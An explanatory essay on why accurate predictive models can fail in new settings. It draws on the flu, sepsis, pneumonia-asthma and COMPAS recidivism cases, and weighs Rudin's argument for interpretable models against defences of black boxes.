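A network that recognises diseased lungs and a network that recognises side markers can have the same test score. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification. The training data and the held-out test do not determine which of many equally accurate rules training will produce, and those rules may perform very differently elsewhere.

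Underspecification is closely related to Breiman's Rashomon effect. Breiman was mainly concerned that equally accurate models differ on which inputs matter, whereas underspecification concerns how such models perform under new conditions.

Suppose a number *y*, the severity of a patient's disease, equals a measurement $x_1$ of the lungs plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. At the hospital that supplied the data, a second measurement $x_2$, which depends on the side marker, happens to equal $x_1$ in every image. Consider all rules of the form

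$$\hat y = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$$

At this hospital every choice of *w* gives the same predictions and therefore the same error. At another hospital, where the two measurements differ, the expected squared error is

$$E\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (1-w)^2\,E\big[(x_1-x_2)^2\big]$$

The extra error is zero for a rule that uses only the lungs (*w* = 1), a quarter of the full amount for an equal mixture, and the full amount for a rule that uses only the marker (*w* = 0). A million more test images from the first hospital could not show which rule the training had produced. To choose between the rules, someone needs either images in which the two measurements disagree or the knowledge that a side marker has nothing to do with disease.

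### Can a simpler model be safer?

Efron suspected that complicated algorithms are especially vulnerable to change. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which he would be right. It splits the relationship between inputs and outcome into a linear part, which is the same everywhere, and a non-linear part, which may vary from place to place. A flexible model learns both parts at the hospital where it is trained, while a linear model learns only the linear part.

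Let $g_s$ be the non-linear part where the model was trained and $g_t$ the non-linear part where people use it. With unlimited training data and the same mix of patients in both places, the flexible model's average squared error in the new place exceeds the linear model's by

$$E[g_s^2] - 2\,E[g_s g_t]$$

The linear model is more accurate if this is positive, which happens when less than half of the non-linear part carries over. Suppose a combination of two symptoms adds 10 percentage points to a patient's risk at the first hospital, beyond what the linear part predicts. If it adds only 4 points at the second hospital, the flexible model is wrong by 6 points for such patients and the linear model by 4. If it adds 7 points, the flexible model is wrong by 3 and the linear model by 7.

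The linear model may have a further advantage when data are limited, because a flexible model usually has more to estimate. But Lin and colleagues stress that linear models offer no protection when the relationship that changes is linear.

That caveat applies to much of what went wrong in these cases. Google's flu predictor was a linear regression with one input. The first sepsis model was a logistic regression, and the more flexible model that replaced it did better at all four health systems. In the X-ray study, logistic regression failed as badly as the neural network. None of these cases is a clean test of Lin's argument. With the sepsis model, for example, Epic also changed the inputs and the definition of sepsis, and let hospitals retrain the model. But the cases show that a simple model can be as wrong as a complicated one if the meaning of one of its inputs changes.

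### What would have caught these failures?

Testing at another hospital revealed the weaknesses of both the first sepsis model and the X-ray networks, although the sepsis result came three years after the model's release. Testing in another place could not have helped much with Google's flu estimates, because the changes that made them inaccurate had not happened yet. Google did check its estimates against separate figures from Utah and found a correlation of 0.90, but people in Utah had the same winters and used the same search engine as everyone else.

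Monitoring suited the flu predictor much better, because the CDC published the true figure within two weeks of each estimate. People can see that a predictor needs correcting when it is too high in 100 of 108 weeks, even if they don't know why it is too high. Regular recalibration against the CDC's figures, as in the combined method, would have removed much of the error. It would have helped less at the start of the 2009 pandemic, when nobody yet had data on how people search during one.

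Some knowledge of where the data came from, even without a full account of the disease, would have given an earlier warning in all three cases. A radiographer knows what a side marker is for, and a doctor knows that an antibiotic order reflects a colleague's suspicion. Anyone who knew that flu can spread outside winter had reason to test the predictor on an outbreak in another season, or to distrust it if no such data existed. Such knowledge is easy to get, but it can't show how large an error will be, and nobody can be sure they have thought of every shortcut. Researchers had to count the sepsis model's errors to understand them in detail.

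Hospitals now have better ways to check a model before and after they begin to use it. At Mass General Brigham, the new sepsis model ran for more than five months without clinicians seeing its scores. Dutta and colleagues calculated its accuracy for each week and found no sign of drift. Lin and colleagues recommend holding out whole hospitals or periods rather than random patients, and reporting the worst error among them as well as the average. When outcomes take a long time to arrive, they suggest watching for changes in the inputs in the meantime, though this can't replace checking predictions against the outcomes.

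Monitoring becomes harder once clinicians can see the alerts. The standard research definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, it can help create the case it appears to have predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that this might have inflated their 2026 results. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates did not change when the new version replaced the old one. But the old version also sent alerts, so the comparison does not show what the rates would have been without alerts.

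Their study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients first, and replacing a poor one can take years. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model.

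## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

Once doctors act on a sepsis alert, the alert affects the patient's outcome. A research project in Pittsburgh in the 1990s ran into a similar problem before any doctor had used its models. The researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home, where care is cheaper and most people are more comfortable.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% of them died. Each record held 46 facts from around the time of admission, such as age, other illnesses and blood test results. The team used 9,847 of the patients to build eight models, including a logistic regression, a neural network with about 600 weights and a system that learned if–then rules.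 They tested the models on the other 4,352 patients.

For each of the eight models, the team took the patients with the lowest predicted risk and counted how many had died. Among the 30% rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died, for every model. For groups of any size between 10% and 60% of the patients, the eight death rates were within one percentage point of each other. The team estimated that it would need at least 27,000 test cases to distinguish logistic regression from any of the other models.

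*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a later account co-written by a member of the project, gives the neural network a clearer lead. It reports that the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these data, and 0.86 against 0.77 on a second data set. The figures for the second data set match results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the models predicted severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as deaths.

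The wide gap on the second data set is misleading. Logistic regression scored 0.83 when the team trained it on 800 patients but only 0.77 with 1,601, perhaps because of how the team selected its variables. The rule learner scored 0.85, not significantly below the network's score, so the team could have chosen a readable model while losing little accuracy.

### The asthma rule

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains how the rule learner worked. One of its rules classed patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. A set of such rules put 35% of the test patients in a low-risk group, and 1% of that group had died.

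According to Caruana and colleagues, the system also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. The rule described the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would deny asthma patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

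The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that error, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they had no way to find out what else might be wrong. Perhaps pregnant women also received especially intensive care, so that the network rated pregnancy as protective. The team decided against using the network on patients and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

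This story depends on an account published about twenty years later, and the asthma rule appears in neither Ambrosino's paper nor the 1997 study. The pattern itself has better evidence, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they fitted a new kind of model to the 14,199 records. More intensive care is a plausible explanation but a less certain one, because the 46 inputs did not include treatment. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma when their pneumonia was milder, which would lower their death rate in hospital even with ordinary care. In either case, the records would not show that such patients were safe at home.

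### Current practice and changed practice

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose 1,000 people arrive at a hospital with pneumonia, and 100 of them have asthma. The asthma patients receive intensive care and 5% of them die, but 20% would die without hospital treatment. The other 900 receive ordinary hospital care, and 10% of them die.

| | Predicted risk | Deaths under current practice | Deaths if the hospital sends asthma patients home |
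|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 with asthma | 5% | 5 | 20 |
| 900 without asthma | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| Total | | 95 | 110 |

A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts a 5% risk for the asthma patients. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, 15 more people die.

A held-out test cannot reveal this danger, because the asthma patients in the test set also received intensive care. The problem can arise even if the same kinds of patients come to the hospital and only their treatment changes.

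The distinction is easier to state in symbols. Let *Y* be 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise, let *x* be the recorded facts, and let $Y_t$ be the outcome the patient would have under treatment *t*. Write $\pi_0(t\mid x)$ for the share of patients with facts *x* who get treatment *t* under current practice. If doctors choose treatments using only the recorded facts, the risk that a model learns from the records is

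$$p_0(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_t \pi_0(t\mid x)\,P(Y_t=1\mid x)$$

For the decision to send someone home, the hospital needs a different quantity:

$$P(Y_{\text{home}}=1\mid x)$$

For the asthma patients in the example, the first is 0.05 and the second is 0.20. They are answers to different questions, much as in Cox's example of cutting the medical use of X-rays. Lucas's objection to economic forecasts concerns the same difference.

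Testing the model at other hospitals won't reveal the problem if they treat asthma patients the same way. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, also used data on 14,199 inpatients, from which they derived a simple rule that sorts patients into five risk classes. The 2005 study reports that the rule predicted deaths well among 2,287 later patients at five medical institutions. That is good evidence about risk under usual care, but it doesn't show what would happen if doctors changed that care.

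Records of people treated at home are useful but have their own bias, because doctors send home the patients who look well. If doctors notice something that the records omit, home treatment will seem safer than it would be for the patients they now admit.

The researchers knew their data had this limitation. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The 2005 study's estimate of what the neural network could save relied on a similar assumption. If doctors had followed the network's predictions, they would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those 394 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors actually sent home 280, of whom five (1.8%) had a dire outcome.

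This policy would treat more people at home, but it may be less safe than it looks, because 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital. The published counts imply that three of the five dire outcomes were among those 132. If home treatment had raised the three to six, the rate for the whole group would have been 2.0%, higher than the doctors' rate. Cooper and colleagues estimated national savings of almost $1.5 billion a year, but stressed that this was preliminary and depended on their assumptions.

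Randomly sending patients home would settle the question, but it would be unethical because some of them would be severely ill. In 1997 the team suggested giving the model to a random selection of clinicians instead and comparing how their patients did. The 2005 study cites a controlled trial of this general kind with 1,743 pneumonia patients. Giving clinicians a model's predictions of death reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. This result supports using a model much more strongly than a high AUC does, because the trial tested what happened when doctors had the predictions.

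### When a harmful prediction comes true

In the asthma example, the hospital would at least notice that its predictions had become wrong, though only after patients had died. Other models can do harm while appearing to become more accurate.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with advanced cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those expected to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the people it would have helped.

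To use invented numbers, suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones, and radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% in the first group but does not change it in the second.

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital treats everyone | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Hospital treats only slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

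The model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before because the hospital has made the patients with poor prospects die sooner. Conversely, if doctors give extra treatment to the patients a model marks as high-risk and save many of them, the AUC may fall because the model was useful. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might therefore keep a harmful model or withdraw a useful one.

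Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the simple case is enough to show that a model can have a good AUC after its introduction and still be unsafe.

Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted risks with observed rates. It would detect a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients survive. The paper proves that, in its setting, a model stays well calibrated after its introduction only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes treatment only where it has no effect on the outcome. It concludes that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

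That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts and not other benefits. The pneumonia researchers wanted to treat more people at home without changing how many died. If they had succeeded, the model would have stayed calibrated, and it would have saved money and spared people a stay in hospital.

Rebuilding a model with fresh data, as Breiman advised, can make matters worse. In the radiotherapy example, a rebuilt model would predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours. The hospital would go on withholding treatment, and the predictions would be perfectly calibrated. In the asthma example, the rebuilt model would predict a 20% risk, and the hospital would return asthma patients to intensive care. Their death rate would fall to 5%, the next version of the model would rate them as low risk, and the hospital would send them home again. Juan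 Perdomo and colleagues study such repeated updates under the name performative prediction, and ask when a model's accuracy stabilises. The radiotherapy example shows that accuracy can stabilise while patients remain worse off.

### Reading and editing the model

The model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records was a generalised additive model, or GAM. It has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

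For deaths, *g* is the logit function, which Google's flu regressions also used. The model adds up a contribution $f_j(x_j)$ from each input. Logistic regression is the special case in which every $f_j$ is a straight line. A GAM lets each $f_j$ take whatever shape fits the data, and a person can view it as a graph of, say, age against risk. An extended version, GA2M, adds terms for some pairs of inputs, which people can view as heat maps.

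The GA2M for pneumonia had 46 single terms and 10 pairs. It did slightly better than the black boxes in the comparison:

| Model | AUC on the pneumonia test set |
|---|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

The differences are small, and the table omits the neural network, whose reported lead over logistic regression would put it about level with the GA2M. But these results show no sign that readability made the GA2M less accurate.

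The graph for asthma showed a lower risk. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model. The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care, and recommended investigating before anyone used the model.

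Even in a model this simple, one graph does not always show the full effect of an input. The variables in the 1997 study include a count of how many of ten diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. Asthma therefore affects the prediction through its own term and also by raising the count, and a higher count tends to raise the predicted risk. A doctor who wants to know how asthma changes the prediction has to combine both effects.

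The records also do not show what the corrected value should be. In the invented example, an expert who removed the asthma term would raise the prediction from 5% to about 10%, still only half the true risk at home. The correction would also make the model look less accurate on held-out patients with asthma, 5% of whom died, so anyone choosing between the two versions by test error would pick the dangerous one that keeps the asthma term.

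### How people recognised the error

In a talk, Caruana (2017) described a model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95, and said it would be unsafe to use unless an expert could understand and edit it. The asthma case supports this, because people found a problem they had not thought to test for. If they had already suspected asthma, they could have tested the neural network too, by changing that one input and seeing whether the prediction changed.

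Doctors could read the model's asthma rule, but they recognised it as dangerous because they knew about asthma and how hospitals treat it. A reader without that knowledge might have taken it for a discovery. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their graphs causally, because the graphs reflect correlations and can change when someone adds or removes an input and refits the model.

Errors that match what doctors expect are harder to catch. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 86. The paper suggests that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, making them more likely to die, though the jump may also be an artefact of the model. Few doctors would question a graph that shows a higher risk for very old people. If undertreatment caused the jump, a hospital that used the model to reserve intensive care for patients with better prospects would withhold care from people who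 were dying partly because they were undertreated.

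## Recidivism scores and the case for interpretable models

The pneumonia researchers rejected a neural network because they could not find out what else it had learned. Many courts in the United States use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Outsiders cannot inspect its formula because its owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), treats the formula as a trade secret.

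The main version, described in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, uses the answers to 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. One model predicts any new crime and another predicts violent crime. Each gives a score from 1 to 10, where 1–4 is low risk, 5–7 is medium and 8–10 is high. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues note in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018) that courts and prisons use such tools to decide on pretrial release, prison housing and supervision, and that people have recently begun to discuss using them in sentencing.

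A model can be a black box because it is too complicated to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks COMPAS is secret rather than too complicated, since its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if they could see it.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered this secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked his car to a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because he could not challenge a formula he was not allowed to see. The court ruled against him, noting that he could check the answers that went into the score and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But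 it said that judges must not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required a written warning with each score. Judges learn from the warning that the method is secret, but it doesn't help them work out how far to trust the result.

Checking the answers may not help a prisoner much either. In 2017 the lawyer Rebecca Wexler described in *The New York Times* the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State whom the parole board had turned down despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found a mistake in one of the inputs to his high COMPAS score, but without knowing how much weight that input carried, he could not show whether the mistake had affected the board's decision.

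### Two facts or 137 questions

Much of the public evidence about COMPAS comes from Broward County, Florida. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published data on more than 7,000 people who received a score there in 2013 and 2014, including whether they faced a new charge within two years. Researchers usually treat a medium or high score as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, fitted a logistic regression to just two facts about each defendant, age and the number of previous convictions. The regression was right in 66.8% of cases and COMPAS in 65.4%. Neither was very accurate, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right in about 54%.

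Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, got a similar result without any arithmetic for the user. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for a short list of if–then rules. This is a typical result for the Broward County data:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18–20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
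3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Seven of the ten cross-validation rounds produced a list like this one. The other three added a rule for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. The average accuracy was 66.5%, against 66.0% for COMPAS on the same test cases. Eight other methods, including random forests and boosting, did about equally well. Given only age and prior offences as inputs, CORELS found the same two rules in every round, again with accuracy close to that of COMPAS.

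CORELS chooses the list that minimises

$$\frac{\text{mistakes}}{n} + \lambda K$$

where *n* is the number of training cases, *K* is the number of rules and λ is a penalty for each rule. The researchers set λ to 0.005. With 6,217 training cases, an extra rule therefore had to prevent at least 32 mistakes to earn its place.

The search is hard because the roughly 122 available conditions can form about 1.8 million different lists of three rules and 211 million lists of four. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time so that it can avoid checking them all. A later rule applies only to people whom no earlier rule covers, so any mistakes the first rules make are permanent. If those mistakes and the penalty already add up to more than the score of the best complete list so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and every list that begins with it.

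The completed search proves that no other list built from those conditions has a better score on the training data. The proof does not extend to new defendants. Angelino and colleagues also warn that the rules are not causal and that nobody should use them to make policy.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, also compared COMPAS with a simple model on a sample of 1,000 Broward County defendants. The three comparisons agree closely:

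| Simple model | Accuracy of COMPAS | Accuracy of simple model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression, 2 inputs (Dressel and Farid) | 65.4% | 66.8% |
| Rule list, 3 inputs (Angelino and colleagues) | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Logistic regression, 5 inputs (Lin and colleagues) | 65% | 68% |

These figures probably make the simple models look a little better than they are. The researchers fitted them to other defendants from Broward County, whereas COMPAS was designed for use in many places. A fairer test would compare the Broward rule list with COMPAS in a different county.

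The contrast between two inputs and 137 is also misleading. Holsinger and colleagues point out that COMPAS collects many facts that can change, but that relatively few of these contribute to the risk score. Probation officers use such facts to plan help with problems like addiction or unemployment, so a questionnaire can be useful even if most of it doesn't improve prediction.

Two inputs may not be enough elsewhere. In two other states, where the records were richer, Lin and colleagues added ten inputs on topics such as employment and drug use to the basic five. Their model's yes-or-no predictions hardly improved, because few people had a risk above 50% and the best prediction was nearly always "no". But it ranked people by risk more accurately. In one state, the half of the offenders it rated riskiest included 80% of those who later went back to prison, compared with 74% for the LSI-R,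 an established risk assessment tool. This result supports using more information, but not using a black box, since people can still read a logistic regression with 15 inputs.

The rule lists also share the most controversial property of COMPAS, a racial gap in false positives. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be wrongly scored as higher risk. The CORELS lists produce a similar gap, although they don't use race as an input. Angelino and colleagues explain that the Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6. Rules that use age and criminal history therefore flag them more often, including those who don't reoffend. The lists are not necessarily fairer than COMPAS, but anyone can see where the gap comes from and argue about whether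 a court should accept it.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped to develop CORELS, concluded from results like these that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop using black boxes with explanations added afterwards and use interpretable models instead.

A common way to explain a black box is to fit a second, simpler model that imitates its predictions. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, people could use it instead. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases wrongly explains the other 10%, and a defendant has no way of knowing which group they are in.

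A model that reproduces every prediction of another model can still misdescribe how that model calculates them. ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores and concluded that race affected them even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model assumed. Suppose scores fall steeply between 18 and 25. A model that doesn't capture this drop will underestimate the scores of the youngest defendants. Because the Black defendants were younger on average, the model may attribute the difference to race. COMPAS could produce such scores without using race, but this is hard to verify because its workings are secret.

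Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map, like the ones DeGrave's team made for X-rays, highlights parts of an image but does not show what the network did with them. Rudin gives an example where the maps for one photograph of a dog highlight nearly the same areas for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed a decision, such as a loan applicant owing $5,000 less. There may be several such changes, and the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant.

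Her next argument is that errors stay hidden. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

compared with about 3% for a list that needs three facts. Many of the mistakes in a long questionnaire will be harmless if most answers do not affect the score, but with a secret formula nobody outside the company can tell which ones are harmless. Judges face a similar problem with facts that the score leaves out. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes it may not give it enough weight.

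Rudin argues, lastly, that black boxes are usually not much more accurate when the data are structured, meaning that they come as a table of meaningful facts such as age or income. This is the most important step in her argument, because much greater accuracy might make a black box worth these drawbacks. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable additive model instead. It won a special prize, and she reports that the black boxes were no more accurate.

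She had seen the same thing in New York City while predicting manhole fires and explosions. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simpler models and point out mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin's argument about imitation is valid, but it proves less than she wants, because an incomplete description can still reveal a serious fault. DeGrave's team, for example, first suspected the side markers because of its saliency maps. Rudin also accepts that an explanation added afterwards would have exposed a similar fault in another X-ray network. Such explanations seem useful to researchers who are looking for faults and can check what they find, but they are much less suitable as the reason a court gives a defendant.

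### Why noisy data favour simple models

Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. In her 2025 essay on his paper, Rudin argues that his own Rashomon effect shows why this is often false. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that are almost as accurate as the best one:

$$\{\,f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\,\}$$

Here *F* is a large class of models, *L* is the average loss, *f*\* is the best model in the class and ε is the drop in accuracy that people are willing to accept.

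An invented example shows how noise enlarges this set. Suppose that 5% of defendants share a certain record and that 55% of them reoffend. The best prediction for this group is "yes". A model that predicts "no" is wrong about 55% of the group instead of 45%, which raises its overall error rate by only half a percentage point. If everyone in the group reoffended, the same change would raise the error rate by five points. In general, reversing the prediction for a group costs

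$$s\,|2q-1|$$

where *s* is the group's share of all cases and *q* is the proportion who reoffend. The cost is small when *q* is close to one half. With noisy outcomes, models can therefore disagree about many people and still be almost equally accurate, so a simple model loses little by ignoring fine distinctions.

Rudin uses a geometric argument, developed with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, to get from many good models to a simple one. Each model is a point, and models that make similar predictions lie close together. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, and every complicated model has a simple one within a distance of δ, then the model at the centre of the ball has a simple neighbour inside the ball. This neighbour is accurate because every model in the ball is accurate. If the set contains four separate balls, it contains at least four simple, accurate models.

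Noise also makes flexible models overfit more, so analysts have to choose from a narrower class of models, which are usually simpler. Rudin argues that a larger share of the models in that class will then be about equally good.

The theory therefore requires that outcomes be noisy enough to produce a large Rashomon set and that simple models be able to come close to the complicated ones. Rudin does not think linear models always come close enough. She also counts generalised additive models and computer-optimised decision trees as simple, as long as they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. She says finding such models can require far more computing power than Breiman had.

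She exempts tasks with little noise, such as recognising objects in pictures and processing language. If a photograph contains a chair, the right answer is "chair", and complicated neural networks are much better at finding it. Medicine has tasks of both types. There is usually a definite answer to whether an X-ray shows a broken bone, but even someone who has studied the image carefully can't be certain whether the patient will be alive in a year.

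Noise also depends on what the data include. Reoffending may look nearly random to someone who knows only a defendant's age and criminal record, and less so to someone who also knows about their job and drug use. Better data can therefore shrink the Rashomon set, and a complicated model could then, in principle, predict better than a simple one.

The models in a large Rashomon set can disagree about individual people. In the example above, two models with nearly the same accuracy give opposite predictions for one defendant in twenty. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions generated from the Broward County data, all using the same six facts. Choosing one of many such models may also mean choosing which people a court treats as dangerous, and accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer one model to another. Rudin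 sees this freedom as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. That is reasonable if the people affected can see which model the experts picked and object to it.

### Three defences of the black box

Some philosophers think the demand for interpretable models is misguided. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London also warns that a plausible theory can make people less careful about testing whether a treatment works. He prefers a rigorously tested, accurate system to a less accurate one that doctors can explain.

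The best reply is that drug trials test the decision to treat, by comparing patients who take the drug with patients who don't. High accuracy on past records does not test a decision, as the asthma patients in the pneumonia data showed. London's argument is strong for a black box that has passed a trial in which some doctors or judges used it and others did not. It gives little support to one that has only predicted well on past records, and it does not apply where an interpretable model is equally accurate.

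In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) doubts that interpretability is a clear enough idea to be a goal. She argues that people want it for other ends, such as preventing discrimination or justifying a decision, and can often pursue those ends directly. For example, they can check whether a system discriminates by examining its training data and comparing its results for different groups.

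Rudin agrees that interpretability means different things in different fields. Krishnan also gets some support from the case of Rodríguez, who needed someone to correct the wrong answer, rerun the program and tell him the new score, but didn't need to understand the whole formula. But a direct test can find only problems that someone thinks to test for, and nobody had thought to test for the asthma pattern. So Krishnan is right that interpretability is a means to other ends, but it is especially useful when people don't know what might be wrong.

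In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a reliable algorithm can deserve trust even if nobody can follow its calculations. Under this view, called computational reliabilism, evidence of reliability includes testing, expert knowledge and a history of successful use. People already trust many instruments this way. Most patients, for example, trust a thermometer because it has been right before, without knowing how it works.

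A good record supports trust in an algorithm only under conditions like those the record covers. Google's flu predictor had an excellent record before the 2009 pandemic. A thermometer's record is more convincing because people know enough about how it works to understand which conditions could affect it. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that doctors need more than a trustworthy result to be ethically justified in acting on it. This matters even more in court, where a defendant is entitled to dispute the evidence.

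### Do people use interpretable models better?

Both sides tend to assume that people who can see how a model works will use it more wisely. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a linear regression that had either two inputs or eight. Only some participants could see the model's weights, but both versions made the same predictions for the apartments in the experiment.

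Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than other participants did. Participants who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as when it overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers thought the extra information had probably distracted them from the strange apartment.

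The study used apartment prices rather than prison sentences, and its participants were not professionals. Still, the result makes it doubtful that printing a formula next to a risk score would help a judge spot a case the formula handles badly. The result is much weaker evidence against inspecting a model before anyone uses it. The doctors who noticed the asthma rule were looking for faults in the model, with plenty of time and no case to decide. Publishing a formula also lets defendants, lawyers and researchers check it, even if the judge gains nothing from seeing it.

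### A new challenge from tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, a recent type of neural network, are the hardest test of Rudin's claim about accuracy. Such a model is first trained on millions of artificial tables. It then takes a whole table of real training cases as input and predicts the outcomes of new cases without being refitted. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these models, TabPFN v2. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it was more accurate on average than boosted trees, random forests and linear models.

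For classification, its average score was 0.939, against 0.752 for a leading version of boosted trees, when both used their default settings. The researchers had rescaled the AUCs so that the worst method on each data set scored 0 and the best scored 1, so the real gap depends on how widely the AUCs varied. If the AUCs on a data set ranged from 0.80 to 0.82, a rescaled gap of 0.187 would be a real gap of less than 0.004. On a data set with a wider range, the same rescaled gap could be large enough to matter.

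Later results point the same way. The TabPFN-2.5 paper reported in November 2025 that the model beat a standard version of boosted trees on every small or medium-sized classification data set tested. In 2026 the paper introducing a rival model, TabICLv2, reported even better results. A public benchmark called TabArena, which compares methods on 51 data sets, includes a modern version of the additive model that Caruana's team used for pneumonia. In the benchmark's first published results, this model ranked above ordinary linear models but below the best boosted trees. However, rankings and win rates don't measure the size of the differences between methods.

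These results make it hard to claim that black boxes have no advantage at all on tabular data. They also challenge Rudin's theory that noise forces analysts to use simpler models because flexible ones overfit. A foundation model may overfit less because it has already learned from other tables which patterns are common, and it can do this without being any easier to interpret.

A weaker claim still holds, that the advantage is often too small to matter when outcomes are noisy. On the Broward County data, for example, nine very different methods were about equally accurate. This suggests the recorded facts limit accuracy more than the choice of method does, so a foundation model would probably not be much more accurate. For other decisions, someone has to measure the advantage and judge whether it justifies using a model that people can't inspect.

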